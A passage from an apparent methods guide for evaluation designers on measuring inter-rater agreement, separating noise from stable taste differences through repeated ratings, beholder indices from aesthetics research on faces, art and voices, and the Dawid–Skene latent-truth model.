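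Unequal skill or strictness can also lower agreement. In Vanbelle and colleagues' invented example, five obstetricians agree on 73% of recordings on average. One of them calls 60% of recordings abnormal, while the others call between 30% and 45% abnormal. Without that obstetrician, average agreement rises to 88%. Such an outlier is easy to find by looking at each pair of raters, but outliers don't always explain low agreement. In HealthBench, consistent differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

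Sometimes the raters lack evidence, as with the HealthBench prompts that left out context. Raters can also wrongly agree when none of them has the evidence. In one of the simulations, a robot scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see on video, so several viewers could easily agree that the robot had done well.

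The form of a question can confuse raters even when its content is clear. MA-Bench's experts agreed less on negative items, where "pass" meant that the plan contained a mistake. According to the graders' notes, the drop came from this reversal, which has nothing to do with planning.

### What a coefficient allows a designer to conclude

A high coefficient between single raters means that another rater from the same pool would probably give similar answers on similar items. It also makes it unlikely that raters in that pool apply very different personal standards. But raters may agree because they recognize an independent fact, share a standard or make the same mistake. The coefficient can't distinguish these explanations, so the designer still has to find out why the raters agree.

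A low coefficient means that one rater's answer is a poor guide to another's. A designer who collects a single rating per item would then partly reward the model for matching whoever happened to rate it. But the designer can't conclude that the task has no fact of the matter. The coefficient may be low because one answer is rare or one rater is unusual. If neither explains it, the disagreement could be noise or stable differences between raters, and only repeat ratings from the same raters can separate the two.

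No cut-off between high and low agreement applies everywhere. The familiar labels, such as "moderate" for a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60, rest on the opinion of the two statisticians who proposed them in 1977. A cut-off also means little without a confidence interval. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* required an alpha of at least 0.67, and its experts reached 0.69 on whether a state controlled a source. The 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 0.83, so the true alpha could easily be below 0.67.

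Small studies produce intervals that are too wide to use. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five raters and 20 items give a kappa of 0.45 with an interval from 0.22 to 0.67. They calculate that if 35% of cases are abnormal, estimating a percentage agreement of about 80% to within 5 points either way takes 144 items with three or four raters, 121 with five and 95 with eight. Estimating kappa to the same precision takes more data. *Inter-rater agreement of CDC criteria and ASEPSIS score*, a study of wound infections after caesarean sections, needed at least 102 patients for an interval as wide as 0.3 to 0.7, with three raters and an expected kappa of 0.5.

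Extra items can't make up for too few raters if the raters differ greatly in leniency. Each rater provides only one example of how lenient a rater can be, however many items they score. Mondal and colleagues consider five raters whose true ICC for agreement is 0.7 and whose differences in leniency have twice the variance of the remaining error. Even with unlimited items, the interval for the ICC would be more than 0.4 wide. With ten such raters, 114 items could narrow it to 0.3, by one method of calculation.

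A reasonable starting point is at least five raters and 100 to 150 items, with enough examples of the rarer answer to measure agreement on it separately. If a small pilot shows that some raters are much stricter than others, the designer should recruit more raters before adding items.

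## Repeating ratings to separate noise from stable differences

A reader might give a short story a low score because they dislike it or because they were tired that afternoon. A single score can't distinguish the two, but the dislike will probably still be there next month and the tiredness won't. Asking the same people to rate the same items again therefore shows how much of their disagreement is *stable difference* and how much is *noise* that does not recur.

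The clearest results come from a *crossed design*, in which every rater judges every item and then judges it again later without seeing the earlier answer. If raters judged different items, the designer couldn't tell whether a run of low scores came from a strict rater or a weak batch of stories. Few projects use this design, and a systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that papers on language processing rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves.

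### Four parts of a rating

Suppose readers score stories out of 10 and the average score is 5. One story is better than most and typically gets 1 point more. A reader called Ana is generous and typically gives 1 point more than other readers. Ana should therefore give this story 7, but she gives it 9. The extra 2 points may come from a lasting fondness for stories about the sea, or from a good mood or a slip of the mouse. In general:

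rating = average + item + rater + item-by-rater + residual

The *item* part is the view of an item that raters share, and the *rater* part is one person's general leniency. The *item-by-rater* part is that person's lasting reaction to that item, beyond what the first two parts predict. The *residual* is whatever does not recur when the same person rates the same item again.

In a single round, Ana scores this story only once, so we can't tell how much of her 2 extra points comes from her taste for this story (the item-by-rater effect) and how much is noise (the residual). Adding raters doesn't help, because each new rater also scores each item only once. If Ana gives the story 9 again a month later, the extra points probably reflect her taste, and if she gives it 7, they were probably noise. One repeat from one rater is weak evidence, but with repeats from many raters on many items, we can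 estimate the item-by-rater variance from the deviations that recur.

The table compares two invented tasks, scoring stories for quality and scoring scans for signs of disease. The total variance is 1 in both.

| | Stories | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| **Item** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Rater** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Item-by-rater** | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **Residual** | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| **Correlation between two raters** | 0.44 | 0.44 |
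| **Correlation between one rater's two rounds** | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| **Shared part of repeatable judgement** | 57% | 89% |

The last three rows follow from the first four:

correlation between two raters = item / (item + item-by-rater + residual)

correlation between one rater's two rounds = (item + item-by-rater) / (item + item-by-rater + residual)

shared part = item / (item + item-by-rater)

For stories, the three ratios are 0.40 / 0.90, 0.70 / 0.90 and 0.40 / 0.70. They leave out the rater part because a correlation, like the ICC for consistency, isn't affected by how lenient each rater is overall.

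A designer who ran a single round would see a correlation of 0.44 on both tasks and have no reason to treat them differently. Repeating the ratings shows that most of the disagreement is noise on scans but stable differences between readers on stories. If each rater scored the scans many times, two raters' averages would correlate at 0.89, so the designer can reasonably collect several ratings per scan and train on the average. On stories, the same averaging would raise the correlation only to 0.57, so the designer has to find out why readers still differ.

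Psychologists use similar ratios to study taste in faces and art. Simulations suggest that estimating these ratios with reasonable precision takes about 60 raters and 30 items, but most annotation projects have far fewer raters.

### How well people repeat their own preferences

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on stored information about them and the other didn't. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

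Picking at random from the five answer options would have matched 40% of the time, so people did much better than chance, but they still failed to repeat about a third of their preferences. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is still a reason for caution when interpreting agreement between different people. Two people with identical preferences and equally noisy judgement would agree with each other only as often as each agrees with themselves. Without repeated ratings, we can't tell how much of the disagreement among GDPval's experts was a difference of opinion rather than noise. We can't tell from the memory study either, because participants judged only responses to their own questions, so no two people rated the same items.

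Some studies use a crossed model to plan how many raters to hire. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared preferences for text and audio, calculated that audio ratings must be averaged over three or four raters for moderate reliability and about nine for good reliability. If "moderate" and "good" mean the customary 0.5 and 0.75, both figures imply a reliability of about 0.25 for one rater, by the Spearman–Brown formula. This calculation helps set a budget, but it doesn't help decide whether the task has a fact of the matter, because it doesn't separate noise from differences in taste.

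A rater can be sure of one answer and, days later, equally sure of another, so confidence is a poor substitute for repeating the ratings. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters of sentence pairs could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of responses. The paper concludes that much of the variation lies between individuals, not in individuals' own uncertainty. But choosing a single label doesn't show that a rater would choose the same one again.

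### Asking annotators to reject their own answers

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a crossed design. Four annotators each labelled the same 500 pairs of sentences, using AmbiEnt's task and its labels "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), "contradiction" and "neutral". They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every reason given for each item, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own reason for it.

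In one pair of sentences, the first said that students of human misery "can savor" its sadness, and the second said that they would be delighted to see how sad it was. One annotator chose "contradiction" because they took savouring to mean understanding, not enjoying, but later rejected that reason. Apart from this error, two annotators accepted "entailment" and two accepted "neutral", so a real difference seemed to remain.

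Across the dataset, annotators still accepted 88.6% of their own labels. Removing the labels they rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Annotators' own mistakes therefore explain some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The items came from a collection in which earlier raters had disagreed, so ordinary items would probably show fewer mistakes and less remaining disagreement. Removing instead the labels that most of the other annotators had not accepted raised alpha to 0.69. That increase is weaker evidence that mistakes caused the disagreement, because removing unpopular answers tends to raise agreement whether or not they are mistaken.

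The second round was also not a pure repeat, because annotators did not answer the original question again and could see everyone's reasons. In the example, one of the two annotators who accepted "entailment" now rejected "neutral", their original answer. This change may have been noise, or another annotator's reason may have persuaded them. The dataset is useful for seeing which answers people withdraw when they look again, but it can't give the residual variance in the table above.

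### A diagnostic based on who accepts whose answers

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these judgments to ask whether the task behaves as if each item has one correct answer or as if each annotator has their own. Their model predicts whether a judge will accept a label and its reason:

log-odds of acceptance = average + labeler + judge + item + labeler–judge pair

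Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of acceptance to the chance of rejection. The labeler term measures how acceptable a labeler's answers generally are, and the judge term measures how readily a judge accepts answers. The item term is high for items whose answers most judges accept. The pair term is positive if a judge accepts a particular labeler's answers more often than the other terms predict.

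Chew and colleagues expect item variance to be much larger than the other variances if each item has one truth, because everyone would find the same items difficult. If people have individual truths, Chew and colleagues expect labeler and pair variance to be much larger than item variance, because people would consistently side with those who think like them.

| | One truth per item | Individual truths | Result |
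|---|---|---|---|
| **Item** | Much the largest | Small | 0.94 |
| **Judge** | Small | May be large | 1.16 |
| **Labeler** | Small | Large | 0.02 |
| **Labeler–judge pair** | Small | Large | 0.23 |

They conclude that the task is closer to individual truths, but their own prediction doesn't support this. Labeler and pair variance add up to 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance. The one-truth profile doesn't fit well either, because judge variance is larger than item variance. The case for individual truths therefore depends mostly on the judges, who can differ just because some say "yes" more readily.

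In the model, a typical judge accepts a typical answer about 90% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter accepts about three-quarters of answers, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient accepts about 97%. One item described a man called Tommy bringing a picture down on "his head", which could be Tommy's own head or someone else's. One judge accepted all five reasons for this item, which between them supported entailment, neutral and contradiction. Another judge rejected all five, including their own. These two judges clearly had different standards for what counts as a good reason, but that doesn't show that they understood the sentence differently.

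Four judges are also too few to measure how much judges vary. Even if each judge's strictness were known exactly, the 95% interval around a variance of 1.16 would run from roughly 0.4 to 16, so judge variance could easily be smaller than item variance. The pair variance is also doubtful because four of the 16 pairs are annotators judging their own answers. People who recognise or favour their own reasoning would produce pair variance without any shared outlook.

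The model also has no term for a judge's reaction to a particular item. It would detect two annotators who consistently side with each other, but it would leave lasting differences over individual items in the unexplained variance, mixed with noise. Those differences made up 30% of the variance for stories.

Chew and colleagues base a further argument on how often annotators withdrew their own labels, which varied a great deal between annotators (1.41) and hardly at all between items. But some annotators would also withdraw more labels than others if they answered carelessly at first or reviewed their answers more strictly. Annotators also withdrew fewer labels on ambiguous items, which the researchers take as a sign that people found their own interpretations coherent. At least part of this result comes from how ambiguity is defined. An item counts as ambiguous when annotators accept more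 than one label for it, so an annotator who stands by an unusual answer helps to make the item ambiguous.

Their estimate of within-person noise has a similar problem, because its two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label as an error, not two occasions when someone answered the question. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that pair variance can't prove several answers are valid, since annotators may agree because they share a habit such as relying on matching words. A firmer test would have many more annotators answer the original question twice, without seeing anyone's reasons.

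### When the second round is not a true repeat

A rater who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent. In the scan example, suppose memory raises the correlation between rounds from 0.50 to 0.70. The shared part then appears to be 0.44 / 0.70, or 63%, instead of 89%. This makes noise look like stable differences between raters, so a factual task seems more like a matter of taste. The designer can reduce the effect by waiting several weeks, shuffling the items and mixing in new ones.

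Long gaps between rounds are also a problem because raters can change. In *Let's agree to disagree* (2019), a model flagged two raters as inconsistent, and both turned out to have had clinical retraining, which may explain the shift in their labels. Such a change lowers the correlation between rounds, so the designer would mistake learning for noise.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. If each annotator's judgement had stayed the same and only the noise had changed, they should not have agreed with each other more than each agreed with their own earlier scores. Both must have changed how they scored in a similar way between rounds, perhaps because they had come to understand the task in the same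 way. A designer who sees this pattern should not use the rounds to estimate noise.

Comparing repeated labels piece by piece can also make a rater look much less consistent than they are. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person repeatedly labelled the functions of successive pieces of the same texts. For *Inanna's Descent*, a Sumerian poem, two runs started the same function at the same place only 8 times, compared with 6.3 expected by chance. But they started it one piece apart 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. The person saw much the same sequence each time but marked the parts as starting in slightly different places.

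Language models make it easy to repeat ratings, but the results are easy to misread. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), three OpenAI models rated metaphors in two separate sessions, and their scores from the two sessions correlated above 0.90 when the researchers used the programming interface. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found much less consistency when models judged chatbot answers. Qwen 3, the most consistent model on that test, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Such inconsistency is a good reason to distrust a single run. But a model with no randomness in its settings would repeat its mistakes perfectly, so high consistency is weak evidence of correctness. Three runs of one model also can't replace three raters, because they don't measure how judges differ.

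### Careless raters and genuine dissenters

Paid raters sometimes click through without reading, and one response is to remove anyone who disagrees with the rest. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters that score raters by their answers alone. They used two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified careless raters. In one, 123 people had rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and the checks had flagged 19 of the raters. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom had been flagged.

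On the survey, no filter ever identified careless raters more accurately than keeping everyone. On the harmful-language ratings, two of the three filters did better than keeping everyone, but only when they removed fewer than a tenth of the raters. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average ratings moved further from those of the careful raters. The filters were often discarding people who had read the items and disagreed.

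These methods work best against people who answer at random, as Fleisig and colleagues confirmed by adding artificial raters. But most of the real careless raters had answer patterns like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, and a rater who always says "no" can agree quite well with the majority when most answers are "no".

Repeating ratings exposes careless raters who click at random, but not those who always answer "no". Random clickers will disagree with themselves in the second round, so their ratings add to the residual. A rater who always answers "no" agrees with themselves perfectly but never reacts to the items as others do, so their ratings add to the item-by-rater part and look like unusual but lasting opinions.

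Fleisig and colleagues suggest filtering raters on evidence other than agreement, such as the time they spend on each item and their performance on test questions with known answers. This matters even more for diagnosing a task than for cleaning data. Filtering by agreement removes consistent dissenters, which shrinks the item-by-rater variance and can make a matter of taste look like a matter of fact. A designer who filters should report the variance components with and without the removed raters.

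### What a stable difference may be

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that people interpret disagreement circularly. They call a task subjective because its labels vary, then treat the variation as legitimate because the task is subjective. Repeated ratings partly avoid this circularity because they can show how much of the variation recurs without any assumptions about the task. But they don't show whether the recurring variation is legitimate.

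Chew and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. An annotator with medical knowledge marks it true in both rounds, while one without marks it false in both. Their disagreement is stable even though the question has a right answer. If the story readers in the table were instead doctors and laypeople judging medical claims, the shared part could still be 57%. Models that assume a latent truth would treat such differences as errors because of that assumption, not because the repeated ratings have shown them to be errors.

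If some raters misread dust on a retinal photograph as a lesion every time, their mistake adds to the item-by-rater part, but if every rater does so, it adds to the item part and makes the shared judgement look stronger. The 89% for scans therefore shows that raters would mostly agree once the noise was gone, but they could still be wrong.

Recording each rater's training and experience lets the designer check whether expertise explains the stable differences. If nearly all the dissenters lack training that the others have, unequal expertise is a likely explanation. If equally experienced raters keep disagreeing, they may still have learned different rules or make different mistakes, so the designer should have them explain their ratings of the items on which they differ most.

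## How much taste in faces, landscapes and art is shared

Psychologists who study beauty have probably used repeated ratings most thoroughly. They ask people to rate the same faces, paintings or voices twice, then measure how much of the variation that persists across both occasions is shared between people. Beauty is a useful test of the method because many people assume it is purely a matter of taste. In studies of faces and paintings, the shared portion has ranged from about a seventh to more than two-thirds, depending on the raters and what they rated.

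### The beholder index

The psychologist Hönekopp set out the approach in *Once more: Is beauty in the eye of the beholder?* (2006). Hönekopp argued that researchers had misread Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how reliable an average rating is. Alpha is usually high for the attractiveness of faces, and researchers had concluded from this that people largely share one standard of beauty. But an average can be reliable even when individual raters disagree, as with the 50 readers of short stories. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, for example, the average beauty ratings from two halves of a panel correlated at 0.976, but one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40.

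Hönekopp had people rate every face twice and proposed a *beholder index*, the share of lasting judgement that comes from private taste. It has two versions:

b₁ = item-by-rater / (item-by-rater + item)

b₂ = (item-by-rater + rater) / (item-by-rater + item + rater)

Each term is a variance, and both versions leave out the residual. b₁ is 1 minus the shared part in the earlier table, so it is 0.43 for the stories and 0.11 for the scans.

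The versions differ in how they handle leniency. Suppose three faces have average scores of 3, 4 and 5, and one person gives them 1, 2 and 3. The order is the same, so b₁ ignores the low scores, treating them as a habit of using the scale. b₂ counts them as private taste, because the person may really find all three faces less attractive. The choice matters a good deal for the scans, where b₂ is 0.27, more than double b₁.

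Across three experiments with different faces and raters, Hönekopp found that private and shared taste had about equal weight. In the first experiment, private taste's share (b₁) was 0.49. When women judged men's faces, it was 0.37, or 0.53 if differences in raters' average ratings also counted as private taste (b₂). Cronbach's alpha could be as high as 0.95 even when private and shared taste had equal weight.

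### Abstract art and other people's taste

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method to compare faces with art. They asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, twice, a week apart. They randomly assigned some of the women to follow their own taste and the rest to ignore it and judge what other people in general would like. The table leaves out some small differences between the two sessions.

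| | Artworks, own taste | Artworks, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Item** | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| **Item-by-rater** | 1.34 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| **Rater** | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| **Residual** | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| **b₁** | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| **b₂** | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

When the women followed their own taste, about three-quarters of their lasting judgement of the artworks was private, compared with about 40% for the faces. Part of this gap may come from the questions, which asked how much they *liked* each artwork but how *attractive* they found each face. Someone can see that a face is attractive without much liking it. Leder and colleagues had no sound way to test whether the differences between indices were statistically significant.

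Asking the women to judge for others lowered the private share for both faces and artworks. For faces, the item variance rose, which suggests that the women knew of a common standard and applied it. For artworks, the item variance stayed the same while private taste fell and noise rose, so the women apparently set aside some of their own taste without knowing what standard to use instead.

The average scores show the same pattern. The two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for artworks. Each group's averages for the artworks had a reliability of about 0.92, so noise explains little of the lower correlation. A designer who asks raters what most users would prefer, instead of what they prefer themselves, may therefore get a ranking of artworks that differs from what people like.

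### Landscapes, buildings and voices

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) measured agreement on five kinds of image by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated the correlations from the published data as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for the interiors of buildings, 0.38 for exteriors and 0.31 for artworks. People agree more with an average than with one another, so the agreement between two individuals is lower. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of it, about 0.7 for faces and 0.1 for artworks.

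Noise in the ratings does not explain this gap, because Vessel and colleagues found that people repeated their own ratings about equally well for all five kinds of image. In a second experiment, the same people rated landscapes and the exteriors of buildings. They agreed more about the landscapes, although their ratings of the two were equally reliable. The women in Vienna repeated their ratings a little less well for art than for faces (0.71 against 0.80), but that difference is much too small to explain why two women's ratings correlated at about 0.2 for art and 0.5 for faces.

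In another task, participants had to press keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen. Faces again produced the most agreement, followed by landscapes, so the ranking did not depend on what people said. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), an announcement of the results, overstates them by claiming that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. Agreement on artworks was weak but positive, so one person's favourite was still slightly more likely than other works to please someone else.

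Vessel and colleagues suggest that people share more taste in natural things than in human-made ones because faces and landscapes matter to everyone's daily life in similar ways. Later results fit this only partly. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (2026) found that a model trained on some viewers' ratings predicted other viewers' ratings less well for *Loving Vincent*, an artistic film, than for *Home*. But taste in voices seems mostly private, even though a human voice is as natural as a human face. Bruder and colleagues had 62 people in Germany rate 330 recordings of 22 Brazilian singers on two occasions. They expected the most agreement on lullabies, which exist in many cultures, and the least on opera, but listeners agreed equally about lullabies and opera, and less about pop. The private share of taste (b₁) was between 0.59 and 0.75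 for every style of singing and speech.

However, the singers were all highly trained women performing the same few melodies, and recordings that similar would give listeners little to agree about.

### How the items, raters and question change the share

The beholder index (b₁) compares private taste with the differences between items, so it depends on which items the researchers choose. If Leder and colleagues had doubled the item variance by using a wider range of faces, b₁ for faces would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.22 without any change in anyone's taste. To bring b₁ for artworks down to the level for faces, they would have needed about five times as much variance between the artworks. Including obviously bad paintings might have provided some of that variance.

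Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, found a b₁ of 0.31 for attractiveness, lower than Hönekopp's 0.49. They suspect the difference arose because their faces had a wider age range, about 20 to 70 compared with Hönekopp's 16 to 37. Their student raters probably agreed that older faces were less attractive. A designer should therefore calculate the index on short stories as similar in quality as those the reward will have to compare.

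How much taste is shared depends on who the raters are as well as on what they rate. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. In one, 553 people rated artworks, and giving a model 100 of a person's ratings raised the correlation between its predictions and that person's other ratings from 0.43 to 0.55. For 129 university students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks, the same information raised the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.50. The difference remained when Higashi cut the larger dataset down to a similar size. The students therefore had much more similar tastes, but the comparison can't show whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale was responsible.

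Higashi also asked what private taste consists of. With faces, people mostly valued the same features but gave them different weights. With artworks, people differed most in how much they preferred figurative to abstract art. Most leaned towards figurative works, but 28% of the larger group leaned towards abstract ones. A reward based on the average would push a model away from what those people like. Preferences ran continuously from one side to the other, so a designer couldn't fix the problem by splitting raters into two groups.

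The private share depends on the question, even when the people and pictures are the same. Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, had 100 students in Vienna rate three abstract artworks on 14 scales. The private share was 0.34 for whether a work was warm or cold, 0.86 for whether they liked it and 0.97 for whether it was interesting. Three artworks are very few, and the estimates moved when the researchers repeated the study with 50 new people. The private share for whether a work was happy or sad, for example, fell from 0.41 to 0.21. But it was still much higher for liking (0.85) and interest (0.95) than for warmth (0.41). Knowing that a task is about art is therefore not enough to tell how far people will agree, since they may largely share a description of a painting and still disagree about its appeal.

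### Where individual differences come from

Studying twins is one way to trace these differences to their causes. Genes probably contribute to a trait if identical twins resemble each other more than non-identical twins do, because identical twins share nearly all their genes and non-identical twins share about half on average. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, analysed ratings from two samples of Australian twins (1,547 and 1,231 people). Both samples rated faces and scenes, and the first also rated abstract images. Unlike Vessel and colleagues, they found more agreement about scenes than about faces, which again suggests that such rankings depend on the images and the raters.

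In the first sample, identical twins' ratings correlated at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.60 for non-identical twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Genes therefore had only a small effect on which images people preferred. They had more effect on how close a person's taste was to the average (*taste-typicality*), explaining 36% of the variation for scenes and 33% for faces.

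For abstract images, the best-fitting model attributed none of the variation in how typical people's tastes were to genes and 29% to surroundings that twins shared, such as their upbringing. This result is uncertain because the 95% interval for the genetic share reached 37% in a fuller model that allowed for genetic effects, and there was no second sample to check the result.

The twin data also provide some evidence on leniency, which separates b₁ from b₂. Genes explained 26% to 41% of the variation in how highly people rated images overall. A genetic effect remained after Bignardi and colleagues adjusted for people's tendency to give high scores when rating faces on something other than beauty. Leniency therefore seems to be more than a habit in how people use the scale, which is a reason to report b₂ as well as b₁.

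Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that people with unusual taste in images tend to have unusual taste in sounds (*"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*). So when a designer decides whose ratings to keep, a rater who departs from the majority on several tasks may look careless but could just have unusual taste.

### Shared taste and independent facts

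A large shared part is not enough to show that raters are detecting a fact. Ratings collected by Kramer and colleagues show why. Each of six groups of ten students rated photographs for one trait, twice in the same session. The table gives the shared part (1 − b₁) for faces that the students did not recognise.

| Trait | Shared part |
|---|---|
| **Age** | 82% |
| **Masculinity or femininity** | 79% |
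| **Attractiveness** | 69% |
| **Trustworthiness** | 59% |
| **Dominance** | 45% |
| **Resemblance to the rater's own mother or father** | 18% |

Age, which is an independent fact, has the largest shared part. Attractiveness is not far behind, and the students also shared most of their lasting judgement of trustworthiness, although faces are at best a weak guide to whom one can trust. The shared part is small for whether a stranger looks like your mother, which is hardly a matter of taste, because each student had a different parent in mind and so was answering a different question. With only ten raters per trait the percentages are rough, but a scale running from fact to taste would not easily explain the first and last rows.

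People may share a taste because of common biology or because they have seen and heard similar things. Adults reliably prefer symmetrical patterns, which could plausibly be due to biology, but they may have acquired the preference through exposure. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, describes an experiment in which four-year-olds paid more attention to symmetrical patterns without preferring them. Comparing distant cultures can help separate the two explanations. Kramer and colleagues cite a study in which Americans and the Tsimane, an isolated people in the Bolivian Amazon, agreed fairly well about which faces were attractive, and shared media are unlikely to explain that agreement.

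Like Cronbach's alpha, cross-cultural averages can hide disagreement between individuals. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (2026) reports that the cultures ranked smells similarly, with an average correlation of 0.79, and that fish came last in all of them. The Hadza of Tanzania gave fish an average score of 48.5, with a standard deviation of 47.9. If the scale ran from 0 to 100, that average is near the middle and the standard deviation is almost the largest possible, so nearly everyone must have chosen a score close to one end or the other, far from the average.

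Neither explanation would make taste a matter of independent fact, since symmetrical faces would still be beautiful only because people find them beautiful. People might also agree without sharing a standard, because personal standards can coincide.

### Whether experts agree more than novices

Trained judges may share a standard even if taste among ordinary raters is largely private. Specker and colleagues tested this because philosophers such as Hume have argued that some people are better judges of art than others. They compared 50 art history students with 50 psychology students. On whole artworks, the art history students agreed with each other more than the psychology students did on eight of the 14 scales and less on the other six. Their private share for liking was 0.81, against 0.91 for the psychology students. They agreed more on nearly all the scales, 12 of the 14, only when they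 saw an artwork's lines without its colours.

This is weak evidence that experts lack a shared standard. Art history students are not yet critics, and they had to rate every image on all 14 scales, whereas critics choose the words that suit a painting.

In the study of voices, listeners with more musical experience agreed more with the rest of the panel about singing, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.40 for the three styles, but there was no such relationship for speech. Closer attention alone should have increased agreement about speech too, so the experienced listeners had probably learned something specific to music. But Bruder and colleagues compared them with the whole panel, not with one another, so the result does not show how much experts agree among themselves.

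If experts agree more than novices, training may have helped them notice things that novices miss, such as a singer drifting off pitch, or it may have taught them all the same conventions. A designer who finds that ordinary readers' judgements of short stories are mostly a matter of private taste could ask experienced fiction editors to rate the same stories. If the editors agree much more, the designer should check whether editors who trained in different traditions also agree with each other.

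## Testing whether one hidden answer explains the ratings

Some stable differences arise because certain raters keep making the same mistakes. If every item has one correct answer, a designer can try to estimate it from the ratings alone by working out which raters are usually right and giving their answers more weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a way to do this for patient records, which contain errors and whose true values may be unknown. Researchers now use the same model to combine labels from crowdworkers and language models.

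The model assumes that a correct answer exists, so fitting it can't show that one does. Other methods make the same assumption but test whether the ratings fit the pattern it predicts. Because the ratings can fail that test, these methods are more useful for judging whether a task has a fact of the matter.

### How the Dawid–Skene model works

The model assumes that each item has a true label that nobody observes, which is its *latent truth*. Each rater has an error table showing how often they give each answer when the true label is one thing or another. A strict nurse who judges patient summaries might have this table:

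| True label | Nurse says "safe" | Nurse says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 70% | 30% |
| **Unsafe** | 5% | 95% |

This nurse is about three times as likely to say "unsafe" when a summary is unsafe as when it is safe, so an "unsafe" rating is fairly weak evidence. A "safe" rating is much stronger evidence, because the nurse is 14 times as likely to give it when the summary is safe as when it is unsafe. A majority vote gives both ratings the same weight.

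Now take a simpler case, in which each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is true. Three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 answer "yes", "no" and "no", and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of getting these three answers is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the truth is "yes"

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the truth is "no"

The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%. "Yes" is more likely even though most raters answered "no", because the first rater's answer favours "yes" by 9 to 1, while each of the other answers favours "no" by only 1.5 to 1.

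Nobody knows the raters' accuracies at the start, so the model estimates the answers and each rater's error table in turn. It can begin by treating the majority vote as the truth and using it to fill in the tables. It then uses the tables to re-estimate the answers, as above, and the new answers to correct the tables. The re-estimated answers are kept as probabilities, so the item in the example counts as 0.8 of a "yes" item and 0.2 of a "no" item when the tables are next updated. The process stops when the estimates hardly change.

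*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when several annotators label the same items and each may have their own systematic bias. It also notes that the model beats majority voting when annotators make different kinds of error. With yes-or-no answers, a designer needs at least four raters to begin checking the model's fit. The unknowns are two error rates for each rater and the share of items whose true answer is "yes". With two raters, there are five unknowns and only three independent proportions to estimate them from. With three, there are seven unknowns and seven proportions, so the model can often match the ratings exactly, whatever produced them.

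*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the model to combine two language models' classifications. The researchers started the estimation from 400 human labels and built in a preference for accurate raters. With only two raters, the result must depend heavily on those choices.

### Why the model also finds an answer in pure taste

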